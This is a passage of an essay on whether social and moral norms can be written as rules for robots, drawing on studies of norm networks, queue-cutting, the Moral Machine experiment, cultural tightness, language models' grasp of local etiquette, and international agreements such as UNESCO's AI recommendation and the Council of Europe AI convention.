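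Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, propose that people hold norms in structured networks that they keep updating, and that a setting activates parts of these networks. In the 2019 paper, Malle, Bello and Scheutz suggest that each network has a core of strong or widely shared norms surrounded by weaker ones. People's answers about a library fitted this picture, and the norms they mentioned early tended to be the ones most people mentioned.

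It is not yet clear how the activation works. People may recognise a place as a library and then recall its norms as a set. Alternatively, each thing they notice, such as an empty chair, somebody else's phone or a person giving a speech, may bring its own norms to mind. If the second account is right, "the rules of the library" are just the norms that a particular combination of people and objects brings to mind, so they do not exist as a unit that anyone could write down.

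### They conflict, and doing nothing may break one

When a host asks a dinner guest about soup that is too salty, the guest has a reason to be honest and a reason to be kind. Most people would choose to be kind. But if the host is about to open a restaurant and wants a frank opinion, the guest should probably be honest, even though the soup and both norms are the same.

One way to handle such conflicts would be to give every norm a strength. Malle's *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* reports four studies in which people consistently ranked expressions such as "frowned upon", "unacceptable" and "forbidden" in the same order. A programmer could use that ranking as a scale, but would still have to work out where honesty about soup belongs on it in a given situation. According to the IEEE's guidance, designers can build in some priorities, such as ranking harm avoidance above honesty,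 but in many cases the priorities depend on the context.

Everyday norms also require people to act in ways that suit the situation. Arkin wrote the law of armed conflict into his governor entirely as prohibitions, so a robot that held fire could not violate any of them. In everyday life, doing nothing can break a norm. If a woman's husband has just died, a neighbour who passes her on the stairs without a word has done something wrong, though a list of prohibitions would probably not mention it. He has to say something that suits how well he knew them both.

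Malle and colleagues point out that prohibitions rule out actions without suggesting what to do instead. To behave appropriately, a robot also needs instructions, but in their experiments instructions carried over least from one scene to another. Malle and Robbins (2025), in *Norms*, argue that social and moral norms are difficult to separate without adopting a particular theory of how they differ, so a designer could not easily discard etiquette and keep only morality. For example, silence on the stairs could count as bad manners or as unkindness.

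### When people excuse a queue-jumper

Sometimes it is right to break a norm. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied this using one of the simplest norms, that people in a queue wait their turn. They recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed attention checks. The 25 stories were set in a deli, an airport security line or a queue for a bathroom, and each participant read stories from one setting. In the deli stories, one customer has dropped his spoon, another wants more tap water, a third wants to buy a soda, and a diabetic urgently needs sugar. At the airport, one traveller's flight leaves in 20 minutes and another's in three hours.

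Participants said whether it was acceptable for the person to cut the line. They also rated how much better or worse off this would leave that person, the people at the front, middle and back of the line, and everyone in line combined. They were also asked what would happen if everyone in the same situation cut the line.

The share of people who approved of cutting in line varied by degrees from story to story, which neither of two simple rules would produce. If people had applied "no cutting", they would have rejected nearly every case. If they had allowed it for anyone not asking for the main service, which at the deli is buying food, the stories would have fallen into two clear groups. Of all the ratings, the one about everyone doing the same correlated most strongly with the verdict. The worse off people would be if the exception became general, the less likely participants were to allow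 it.

This suggests that people think about what the queue is for. The deli's queue would work much as before if everyone who dropped a spoon could fetch another, but there would be no queue if everyone who wanted a sandwich could go to the front. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes a version with 403 participants and a fourth location, a classroom. Its stories deliberately varied whether the person was defeating the line's function. In one of them, somebody has already waited in line and received an apple, but the apple is rotten.

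The evidence for this kind of reasoning is suggestive but not conclusive. A correlation does not show how people reached their verdicts, and the question about everyone cutting in is itself about consequences. Each person could answer only yes or no, so the gradual variation might also come from different people applying different simple rules. Awad and colleagues also stress that they are describing what people think is right, which may not be what is right.

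On any of these readings, the result is awkward for someone trying to codify the norm, because "wait your turn" does not state its exceptions and no text mentions the spoon. The law of armed conflict often does state its exceptions, as it does for hospitals, so the programmer knows that an exception exists, even though deciding whether it applies may be difficult.

### One rule for a skipped pill

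All of these difficulties arise when a father has been skipping his pills and his daughter calls his care robot to ask how he is. At least four norms affect how the robot should answer.

- Privacy: he is an adult in his own home, and he has asked the robot to keep the matter quiet.
- Safety: if missing the pills could hurt him, someone who can help ought to know.
- Honesty: the robot should not leave his daughter believing something false.
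- Family role: a daughter who looks after her father can expect to hear things that a neighbour cannot, though he may not want his child to manage him.

A programmer might begin with the rule that if the father has missed his pills for two days and his daughter asks how he is, the robot should tell her he has missed them. This rule is defensible for blood-pressure tablets, but three small changes to the story are enough to make it fail.

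Suppose first that the pills are for hay fever. The rule still has the robot report him, which betrays a confidence for almost no benefit. The programmer adds a condition that the pills must be dangerous to miss. This is a good repair, because a pharmacist could list such medicines.

Suppose the pills are still for hay fever, but the daughter asks, "Is he taking all his tablets?" The amended rule requires the robot to keep quiet, but "he's fine" would mislead her and "I'd rather not say" would reveal nearly everything. The programmer could add that the robot must answer direct questions truthfully. Then any relative who learned to ask directly could find out whatever the father wanted to keep private.

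In the third version, the pills are for blood pressure again. They made him dizzy, so he rang his doctor, who told him to stop taking them until his appointment on Friday. The medicine is on the dangerous list and he has missed two days, so the rule requires a report. But the doctor, who most needs to know, already does, and the man may be planning to tell his daughter himself. An exception for medical advice would help if the robot could be confident about what it overheard of the phone call.

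The rule now has three extra clauses and still doesn't cover a father who is becoming confused or a second daughter he no longer speaks to. Further clauses could cover those cases, but the programmer has to decide what the robot should do in each case before writing the clause, and the existing rule gives little help with that decision. A fixed limit, like the three follow-ups after which one simulated home robot considers reporting a missed dose, is easier to program, but it counts refusals regardless of the reasons for them.

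### A checkpoint, a pharmacy and a road

Some military work also depends heavily on unwritten norms, which complicates the contrast between war, which has agreed rules, and civilian life, which does not. For example, a robot might guard a checkpoint on the road into a village. The law and the robot's rules of engagement limit when it may fire, but they don't specify how to signal a driver to stop in a way he will understand. In the U.S. Army, a raised fist tells a patrol to freeze, but a driver who has never served in an army may not know that. If he keeps going, he looks like an attacker. A robot that isn't programmed with the local norms for gestures could then violate the principle of distinction by firing on a civilian.

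If the car stops, the robot may have to search the people in it. The Fourth Geneva Convention allows only women to search female internees, but it has no such rule for travellers at the roadside. Armies have had to improvise, as the U.S. Marines did in Iraq when they used teams of women, known as Lionesses, to search women at checkpoints. A robot is neither a man nor a woman. Some families might prefer its scanner to a soldier's hands, and others might find it more degrading, so the designers would have to ask them. The robot would also need to know how to address an old man in front of his grandsons, and whether to speak to him before the driver. Getting this wrong would probably break no law, but it could turn the village against the soldiers.

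Parts of civilian life have more precise rules than most of the law of armed conflict. In Britain, a prescription for fentanyl, an opioid, is valid for 28 days, a limit that a machine can check against a calendar. Under the Highway Code, drivers should leave at least a two-second gap on faster roads in dry weather.

Written rules do not cover everything in these places either. Under the Highway Code, drivers should flash their headlights only to let others know they are there, yet British drivers regularly flash them to mean "after you". A self-driving car programmed only with the Highway Code could misread the signal. A pharmacist who follows every regulation still has to judge how loudly to ask a customer about an embarrassing prescription. But the written rules cover most of what could cause serious harm and leave out fairly little.

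| | Narrow role with written duties | Open-ended dealings with people |
|---|---|---|
| War | Attacking tanks inside an authorised zone | Guarding a checkpoint outside a village |
| Civilian life | Dispensing prescriptions | Keeping an old man company |

The division between the columns is therefore more important. Arkin's case for the battlefield relies heavily on narrow missions, and a civilian designer can narrow a robot's role too. As Malle pointed out in his 2015 essay, a robot that works in a home for the elderly does not have to know how to behave in a kindergarten. But a small workplace is not enough to make a role narrow, because anyone might come down the few metres of road at the checkpoint, for any reason.

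War still has two advantages for rule-writing. A commander can issue orders that settle many questions in advance, and an armed robot can usually hold fire when it is unsure. Civilian employers can issue instructions too. Under national guidance on medicines in England, paid home-care workers should raise the matter with their employer if someone declines to take a medicine, so a carer with a defined job has a written duty when someone skips a pill.

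The makers of a care robot could copy this arrangement. When the father first switched the robot on, he could choose which medicines it should track, whom it should tell about a missed dose and after how many days. His choices would answer his daughter's question in most of the versions above, and he would have agreed to the answer himself. But they would cover only the pills. If he told the robot that he had quarrelled with his daughter and did not want to speak to her again, it would have no agreed instructions for how to reply when she rang.

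## How much do norms for machines differ between cultures?

The maker of a care robot will probably want to sell it in more than one country. If the father moved abroad, his own instructions about his pills would still work, but the robot's defaults, such as how close it comes to his chair or how bluntly it reminds him, might not. Researchers have measured many such differences between societies. Some are differences of direction, where one society approves of an act and another condemns it. Others are differences of strength, where both approve or both condemn, but one does so more strongly. For example, people in two towns may both dislike loud phone calls on the bus, but in one they shout at the caller and in the other they only sigh.

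Even a small difference in how much support a norm has can lead a machine to behave in opposite ways, because it often has to either act or not act. Suppose 55 per cent of people in one country and 45 per cent in another want a robot to tell relatives about missed pills. A robot that followed the majority would tell relatives in the first country but not in the second, although the two publics hardly differ.

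### Forty million decisions about a crash

The largest study in this field, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), concerns an emergency that few machines will ever face. Visitors to a website decided what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. In one dilemma, the car can stay on course and kill three elderly people who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside. The site opened in English in 2016 and later added nine other languages. It collected 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

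A session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them test six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: people or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. The other dilemma is completely random. In every dilemma the software also randomly varies whether the car has to swerve, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. According to the paper's supplement, this gives about 26 million possible dilemmas, not counting the random ones.

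The randomness makes it possible to measure one preference at a time. When the young are on one side and the old on the other, both groups are equally likely to be in the car's path or crossing on a red light, so over millions of decisions those influences cancel out. The measure is a difference between two probabilities:

preference for the young = P(spared if young) − P(spared if old)

The worldwide result was 0.49, which means that visitors spared the younger group about three times in four, since one group always dies. The preferences for people over pets and for more lives over fewer were also very strong, and Awad and colleagues suggest that these three could serve as building blocks for machine ethics. Germany's official guidelines for automated driving, however, reject any distinction by age.

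The researchers compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents on nine preferences, using an algorithm to group the countries whose preferences were most alike into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster combines Latin America with France and some places with French ties.

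People in these clusters mostly share the same preferences but differ in how strongly they hold them. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where people also favoured women and the fit more than elsewhere and favoured humans over pets less. The published comparison is easy to misread because the researchers rescaled each preference to show how far a country lay from the average. A low score for sparing the young means that people in that country favour the young less than people in most countries do, though they may still favour them a good deal. Opposite preferences seem to have been rare. Even the preference for sparing women, one of the weaker ones, appeared in nearly all countries.

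The further a country's culture was from that of the United States, as measured by the World Values Survey, the more its respondents' choices differed from American ones, with a rank correlation of 0.49. Respondents from individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving the larger group, while those from collectivist countries had a weaker preference for saving the young, which may reflect the respect those cultures give to older people. Respondents from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally, and those from countries with greater economic inequality treated executives and homeless people more unequally. Awad and colleagues do not claim to have found the causes of these differences.

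### What the game left out

The participants were self-selected visitors who had internet access and had heard of a viral game about driverless cars, and the smallest national samples had barely more than a hundred people. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as definitive, but they find some reassurance in the clusters' resemblance to established maps of world cultures. This resemblance is reasonable evidence that the answers are not just noise, but the same pattern could appear even if young, technically minded people differed from the rest of the population in the same way in every country.

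The dilemmas are also unrealistic. They specify who is elderly, who is an executive and who will die, which no real car can determine with certainty. The car also has no brakes. The game did not offer the default that people preferred in a survey cited in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, which was for a self-driving car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, whether or not this led to the best outcome.

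It also did not allow anyone to say that the car should ignore age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. When one group had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men, 87.7 per cent saved the women. The other group could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally, and 97.9 per cent did.

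Awad, Dsouza and colleagues answered in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the wording had favoured the third option, treating everyone equally, because it was the only one that did not mention killing. They pointed out that such a car could just as accurately be said to "indiscriminately kill" children and elderly people. Bigman and Gray had run a second study with more neutral wording, and support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, though it stayed high on most.

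The reply also included new data from 585,531 visitors who, after their 13 dilemmas, had adjusted sliders to show how much each feature should matter. They could express indifference by putting a slider in the middle. The three methods agree on some features but not on others.

| Feature | Forced choices in the game | Equal treatment offered by Bigman and Gray | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | Strongly favoured the larger group | Most still chose to save more people | Favoured the larger group |
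| Age | Strongly favoured the young | About 80 per cent chose equal treatment | Favoured the young |
| Crossing legally | Favoured the law-abiding | Equal treatment in the first study; 53 per cent favoured the law-abiding in the second | Favoured the law-abiding |
| Sex | Weakly favoured women | 98 per cent chose equal treatment, 93 per cent with the neutral wording | Equal treatment most common |
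| Social status | Favoured high status | 85 per cent ignored status with the neutral wording | Equal treatment most common |

Each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced where people left it. The pattern was the same among those who moved a given slider, which partly answers this worry. Saving more lives is the only preference in the table that people expressed however they were asked, so it is the safest to call widely shared. The results for social status, by contrast, depended on the method: visitors discriminated when they chose between pictures but rejected discrimination when they could state a principle. Bigman and Gray's participants were all American or British, so their result does not show whether people in the Eastern or Southern cluster would favour equal treatment as strongly.

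### The same order at different levels

The website also offered three older puzzles about a runaway trolley that will kill five workers. In Switch, a man can divert the trolley to a track where it will kill one worker. In Loop, the diverted trolley would come back round to the five if the one worker's body did not stop it. In Footbridge, the man has to push a large person onto the track to stop the trolley. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed answers from 70,000 people.

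In all 42 countries, people were most willing to sacrifice one person in Switch, less willing in Loop and least willing in Footbridge. Average approval across countries was 81, 72 and 51 per cent respectively. But the levels varied substantially between countries, most of all for Footbridge, which majorities in some countries approved of and majorities in others rejected. Countries that rank the three cases the same way can therefore still give a machine opposite instructions about Footbridge.

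Approval was higher in countries with high relational mobility, where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones. Earlier experiments had found that endorsing the sacrifice makes people look untrustworthy, and the researchers suggest that people avoid such opinions where friends are hard to replace. The sample was again self-selected, and the researchers estimate that a third of the participants were young, college-educated men.

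### Strict and lenient societies

Most robots will never have to make life-or-death decisions, but many will have to make everyday ones, such as whether to speak. The best-known measure of how seriously societies take everyday norms comes from *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (2011), for which the psychologist Michele Gelfand and colleagues surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations. Tight cultures have stronger norms than loose ones and less tolerance for people who break them. Respondents rated statements about how strictly people in their country follow norms, and rated how appropriate it was to eat, sing, argue or flirt in settings such as a library, a lift and a funeral.

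Pakistan had the highest tightness score, at 12.3, followed by Malaysia at 11.8. Japan scored 8.6, the United States 5.1 and Ukraine, the lowest, 1.6. Nations with a history of dense population, scarce resources, disease or threats from their neighbours tended to be tighter. The score would help a robot's designer decide how cautious the machine should be, since a blunder would probably cause more offence in Malaysia than in Ukraine, but it wouldn't help them find out what counts as a blunder in either country. The data are more than twenty years old, and much has happened since, particularly in Ukraine.

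Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, asked 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 combinations of a behaviour and a situation. Societies whose morality emphasises individual care and liberty were generally more permissive, especially about behaviour that people regard as vulgar, but they were less permissive about behaviour that has bad consequences for others in a particular situation. A programmer who ranked countries on a single scale from strict to lenient might therefore wrongly relax every rule when moving a robot from a tight country to a loose one. The robot could probably ignore couples kissing in the park, but it might need stricter rules about noise.

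Compared with data from about twenty years earlier, norms around the world had also become more permissive overall, but less so for the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. Over a working life of ten or fifteen years, a robot's behaviour could gradually come to seem rude even if its software stayed the same.

### Where a robot should stand and how it should speak

Personal distance is one of the few everyday norms that researchers can measure in centimetres. In *Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (2017), Agnieszka Sorokowska and colleagues asked 8,943 people in 42 countries to mark on a drawing how close another person could comfortably come during a conversation. For a stranger, the average was about 1.4 metres in Romania and a little under 80 centimetres in Argentina. People everywhere want some distance from strangers and differ only in how much, but a robot needs a specific stopping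 distance. If it used the Argentine average in Bucharest, it would stop much closer than most people there want.

People may want a robot to keep a different distance from them than a person would, so these figures may not apply to robots. Michiel Joosse and colleagues, in *Cultural Differences in How an Engagement-Seeking Robot Should Approach a Group of People* (2014), surveyed 181 people in China, the United States and Argentina. In all three countries, people wanted the robot to stay out of their most intimate space. Chinese respondents accepted a closer approach than Americans did. The Argentines answered much like the Americans, although Argentines in the larger survey let human strangers come very near. The sample was small and nobody met a real robot, but the result is a good reason to test how people respond to the robot itself before relying on data about people.

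*Cultural Compass* (2026) similarly criticizes tests of AI systems for not separating norms that apply only between people, such as table manners, from norms for how a machine should talk to a person. A care robot needs to know when to offer the father his soup, but it does not eat, so it does not need to know how to hold a spoon.

The differences are clearer in how people respond to a robot's speech. Lin Wang and colleagues, in *When in Rome* (2010), had Chinese and American participants make decisions with a robot that gave advice either directly or indirectly. The Chinese participants were more likely than the Americans to change their minds when the robot was indirect. A robot that reminds people to take medicine might therefore need to say "Take your tablet now" in one home and "Some people find it easier to take tablets with breakfast" in another, because either reminder might be ignored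 in the wrong home. Maha Salem and colleagues, in *Marhaba, How May I Help You?* (2014), compared Arabic and English speakers who talked to a robot receptionist in Qatar. The Arabic speakers liked the robot more and saw it as more human.

Blame appears to vary less. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (2021), Takanori Komatsu, Bertram Malle and Matthias Scheutz gave American and Japanese participants a dilemma in which a robot or a human could sacrifice one life to save several. In both countries, people blamed the robot more than the human for refusing to act. Two rich countries are too few to establish a universal rule, but the similarity is notable because Japan and the United States are the pair that people most often expect to disagree about robots.

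That expectation has little support. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues questioned 467 people in seven countries for *The Influence of People's Culture and Prior Experiences with Aibo on Their Attitude Towards Robots* (2007). The Japanese respondents were not especially positive about robots, and the Americans were the least negative. In a European Union survey, *Public Attitudes Towards Robots* (2012), most respondents had a positive view of robots in general, but 60 per cent wanted to ban them from caring for children, the elderly and disabled people. People's objections may therefore depend at least as much on the robot's job as on their nationality.

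Most of these experiments compared only two or three countries, often using students and a single short meeting. If Chinese and American students respond differently to a robot, the reason could be culture, but it could also be how much experience they have with robots or how well the script was translated. The studies are also dated, since few participants had ever talked to a machine that could hold a normal conversation.

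### Do language models know the local etiquette?

Many new robots rely on a language model for conversation, and the model's training text includes a great deal about manners around the world. Telling the robot which country it is in might therefore be enough for it to follow local norms. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested this against the survey of 90 societies in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating that people in each society had given to each of the 150 scenarios.

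All four models underestimated the differences between societies, predicting differences that were, on average, 43 to 49 per cent as large as the real ones. They were also poor at predicting which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. The average correlations between their estimates and the survey's results ranged from 0.23 to 0.33, on a scale where 1 means that the two rise and fall across societies in exactly the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated.

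The models did better on norms about kissing and flirting than on norms about talking or reading a newspaper. This may be because people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, so more of that knowledge ends up in the training text. The gap would be a problem for a care robot, which will need the norms for talking far more often than those for flirting.

Asking in the local language helped a little. Algeria and Saudi Arabia offered a good comparison because people in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, but no model reproduced the difference between them in either English or Arabic. When the researchers named no society, the models' answers were closest, in three cases out of four, to the answers they gave for the United States, which were not especially close to what Americans had said in the survey. A robot that isn't told where it is might therefore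 follow a model's inexact idea of American manners.

*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested behaviour, which is more concrete than an average rating on a scale. It used the Persian custom of taarof, in which people politely offer things they may not mean and refuse things they may want. An Iranian taxi driver might say "Be my guest this time" at the end of a ride, but the passenger should insist on paying. A visitor who thanks the driver and gets out has been rude. Many travellers would think it gracious to accept, so the two norms are opposites.

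The researchers wrote 450 role-play scenarios, 70 per cent of which called for taarof. They compared five language models with three groups of 11 people.

| Who answered | Correct when taarof was expected |
|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% |
| People who grew up with Persian as a family language | 60.0% |
| People with no Iranian background | 42.3% |
| Best of the five models, in English | about 42% |

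The best model did about as well as a foreigner. A standard politeness classifier rated 84.5 per cent of one model's responses as polite, but only 41.7 per cent met Persian expectations, so a general instruction to be polite would not have prevented these mistakes. Switching to Persian helped much more than switching to local languages had in the other test. DeepSeek V3's score, for example, rose from 36.6 to 68.6 per cent. The models tested were older, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and current systems may well do better. The groups of people were also very small.

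Other tests cover more countries in less depth. NormAd-Eti, described in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), has about 2,600 stories from 75 countries. The model has to say whether the characters follow local etiquette, break it or do neither. With only three possible answers, such a test can show that two countries judge the same behaviour differently, but not that one holds a norm more strongly than the other. *CultureForest* (2026) partly addresses strength by asking whether it is ever acceptable to violate a given norm in a given country, and requires every question to involve at least one norm that it is never acceptable to violate.

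Both tests draw their norms from the Cultural Atlas, a website that explains attitudes and behaviour in different parts of the world to outsiders. A model could score well by learning the site's generalisations. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) argues that tests of this kind often define culture inconsistently and more simply than anthropologists do.

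### Seven rules in sixty societies

Manners vary widely between cultures. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse looked for something deeper that everyone shares. Their theory is that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation that arise wherever people live together. *Trust and Cooperation* lists the seven problems and the type of morality that solves each.

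| Problem of cooperation | Type of morality |
|---|---|
| Sharing resources with relatives | Family values |
| Coordinating for mutual benefit | Group loyalty |
| Exchanging favours | Reciprocity |
| Settling conflicts by showing strength | Bravery |
| Settling conflicts by giving way | Respect |
| Dividing something that several people want | Fairness |
| Recognising who had something first | Property rights |

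The researchers searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies, drawn from more than 600 sources, for passages that showed whether people regarded these behaviours as good or bad. They found 962 such passages, and in 961 people regarded the behaviour as good. The exception was an anthropologist's report that people in Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, admired open theft as a sign of dominance. Curry told the World Economic Forum (2019) that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code".

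In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used a program to count words associated with each of the seven types in ethnographies of 256 societies, and checked the program against the earlier hand-coding. Most of the seven types appeared in most societies, in every region, with small variations between regions and between ways of making a living. Counting words is cruder than reading but faster, and the larger sample makes it less likely that the first result depended on which 60 societies the researchers had picked.

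This is the best evidence that differences of direction are rare at the most general level, but it is limited even there. The researchers looked only for the seven kinds of behaviour their theory predicted, so they could not discover others. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* points out that the theory neglects disgust, and therefore the purity norms that are important in many cultures. We can also infer little about how people should treat outsiders from approval of loyalty to one's group. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) found that people tended to condemn harmful acts less severely if they had happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority approved of them.

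For a programmer, the larger difficulty is that the seven rules have no order. When the daughter rings about her father's pills, family values are a reason to tell her, and respect for an older man is a reason to keep quiet. Fairness may be another reason to tell her, since she does most of the caring. Robots in Manila and Stockholm could follow all seven rules and still answer her differently, because families there rank the rules differently or disagree about what respect requires. The ethnographies show that people everywhere value both family and respect, but not which they put first when the two conflict.

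### One country, several cultures

Almost all these studies sort people by country, mainly for convenience, but countries are often too large a unit. In *Tightness–Looseness Across the 50 United States* (2014), Jesse Harrington and Gelfand found that Mississippi and Alabama were among the tightest states and California and Oregon among the loosest. Thomas Talhelm and colleagues (2014) found differences within China, where students from rice-growing regions thought more interdependently than students from wheat-growing ones.

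Larger groupings can be worse. The Moral Machine's Eastern cluster includes both Japan and Saudi Arabia, though people in the two countries probably wouldn't say they share a culture. In the trolley study, Asian countries differed greatly from one another. People in China and Japan were among the least willing to sacrifice one person, while Americans were among the most willing of the Western respondents. Earlier studies often compared just these countries, so Awad and colleagues think those studies may have exaggerated the gap between East and West.

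In *The need for and nature of a normative, cultural psychology of weaponized AI*, Clancy, Bode and Zhu (2023) note that groups within the same culture often hold different values, and that values predict behaviour poorly. They recommend studying norms instead, including what people believe their friends, family and colleagues think. They want researchers to study such norms for AI weapons in many countries, because it is unclear whether policymakers' views reflect the public's. They also argue that laws work only when informal norms support them, which would apply to the law of armed conflict as well as to etiquette.

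A household robot deals with individuals, and a national average is a weak guide to what any one of them wants. In the example of the two countries that split 55 to 45 over missed pills, suppose the countries are the same size. A robot that followed the local majority would go against the wishes of 45 per cent of people in each country. A robot that ignored nationality and reported every missed pill would go against the wishes of 50 per cent of people overall, so knowing the country would reduce its mistakes by only five percentage points. The gain would be much larger for taarof, where native speakers mostly agree and outsiders mostly get it wrong. But even there, someone who grew up speaking Persian with her parents in Toronto might expect the ritual from her grandmother and find it odd from a robot.

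## Are there international agreements for civilian robots?

No treaty regulates what civilian robots in general may do in a home or on a street. If one did, robot makers could use it as Arkin uses the law of armed conflict. A care robot that moves from Stockholm to Manila has to adapt to new customs, but the same treaty could apply in both places, since Sweden and the Philippines have joined many of the same treaties. The nearest substitutes are the human rights treaties, two recent texts on artificial intelligence from UNESCO and the Council of Europe, a safety standard for service robots (ISO 13482), and the treaties and regulations on road traffic.

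| Agreement | Who has accepted it | Does it bind them? | How specific is it? | Could an inspector check a robot against it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights treaties | Most states | Yes | Broad rights, many with exceptions | No |
| UNESCO recommendation | 193 states | No | Mostly principles | On a few points |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 21 signatories, one of which has ratified | Not yet in force | Mostly principles | On a few points |
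| ISO 13482 | National standards bodies | No, but it can help to show compliance with law | Detailed on physical hazards | Yes |
| Vienna Convention on Road Traffic | About 90 states | Yes | Detailed on right of way | Mostly, through national traffic codes |
| UN rules on automated driving | Most large car-making countries | Partly | General requirements without numbers | Mainly through the maker's own evidence |

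### Human rights and a closed bathroom door

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) has more than 170 parties, but China has signed it without ratifying it. The Convention on the Rights of the Child has 196, as many as the Geneva Conventions. These treaties cover ordinary life, bind the states that join them, and are accepted about as widely as the law of armed conflict.

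However, these treaties impose duties on states, whereas the law of armed conflict also imposes duties on individuals. If a company's robot films a man in his bath, the company has not breached the Covenant, though his government may have by failing to protect him. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should respect human rights, but the principles are not binding.

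Suppose the father's care robot uses a camera to find its way and notice falls. One evening he shuts the bathroom door and still hasn't come out 20 minutes later. He may have fallen, or he may be reading the newspaper. Should the robot open the door and look?

Article 17 of the Covenant protects people from "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with their privacy and home, and Article 6 protects their lives. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, says that states must also protect people from interference by private persons and companies, and that any interference must be reasonable in the circumstances. The European Convention on Human Rights lets public authorities interfere with private life if the law provides for it and it is necessary for one of several purposes, including protecting health.

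Courts that apply these rights often ask whether a less intrusive measure would have worked, which gives a designer some guidance. So the robot should call through the door before opening it and, instead of a camera, use a sensor that detects a body on the floor. If it has to alert his daughter, it can tell her that he isn't answering, and it doesn't need to send a picture. The privacy is also largely his to give up, so the robot should ask him beforehand what he wants.

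But the designer still has to decide how long the robot should wait. Suppose a 10-minute limit would lead to six needless intrusions a month and a 40-minute limit to only one. With the longer limit, a man with a broken hip would lie on the floor for an extra half-hour. One country could require 10 minutes and another 40, and the European Court of Human Rights might well accept both, because it allows national authorities a "margin of appreciation" in balancing such interests. Like the two officers at the bridge, the designer has no agreed way to weigh one consideration against the other.

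A few human rights have no exceptions, such as the rights not to be tortured or enslaved. A programmer could code these as absolute prohibitions, but a household robot will hardly ever have the opportunity to violate them. Every day, though, it will affect rights such as privacy and family life, which have to be balanced against other interests.

Nobody tests machines against the Covenant either. The Committee reviews governments' reports and hears complaints from individuals against states that have accepted that procedure, usually years after the event.

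### Two texts on artificial intelligence

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. The United States was not a member then. It rejoined in 2023 but has announced it will leave again at the end of 2026. The recommendation calls on states to report on what they have done, but it does not require any specific action.

Most of the text concerns government policy in areas such as data, education and the environment. It mentions care robots but leaves the rules to states, which it asks to develop guidelines for human-robot interaction, with particular attention to the care of older people.

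Under a more concrete passage, states should protect people's right to identify easily whether they are dealing with a living being or an AI system that imitates one, and to refuse the interaction. An inspector could check whether a robot identifies itself as a machine. It is less clear how to apply this right to PARO, a furry robot seal that nursing homes use to calm people with dementia, some of whom take it for a live animal. Carers could explain every morning that it is a robot, but a resident might forget by lunchtime, and being told again might upset her.

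The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has gone further and written a treaty on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the European Union had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, explains that the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards the three.

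Signatories must already avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but they do not yet have to carry it out. Portfolio cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but for now it mainly lets governments show their support for rights-based regulation. The article suggests that governments are slow to ratify partly because of domestic procedures and partly because entry into force would create a conference of the parties. The conference could not impose penalties, but over time it might develop shared expectations of what the convention requires.

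The convention has broad exemptions. It does not cover national defence, so Arkin's drones remain subject to the law of armed conflict instead. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, or to most research on systems not yet available for use.

Home robots normally come from private companies, so a further clause of the convention matters more for them. Each party may either apply the convention's main obligations to private companies or address the risks those companies create through "other appropriate measures". According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, while the EU will apply the obligations through its own AI Act. Different duties could therefore apply to the same robot in Norway and Ukraine, even after all the signatories had ratified.

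The convention's principles include dignity, transparency, privacy and reliability. Like UNESCO's recommendation, it also says states should seek to ensure, as appropriate for the context, that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. This rule would be easy to program, but it doesn't cover everyday norms such as how a robot should behave at a bathroom door.

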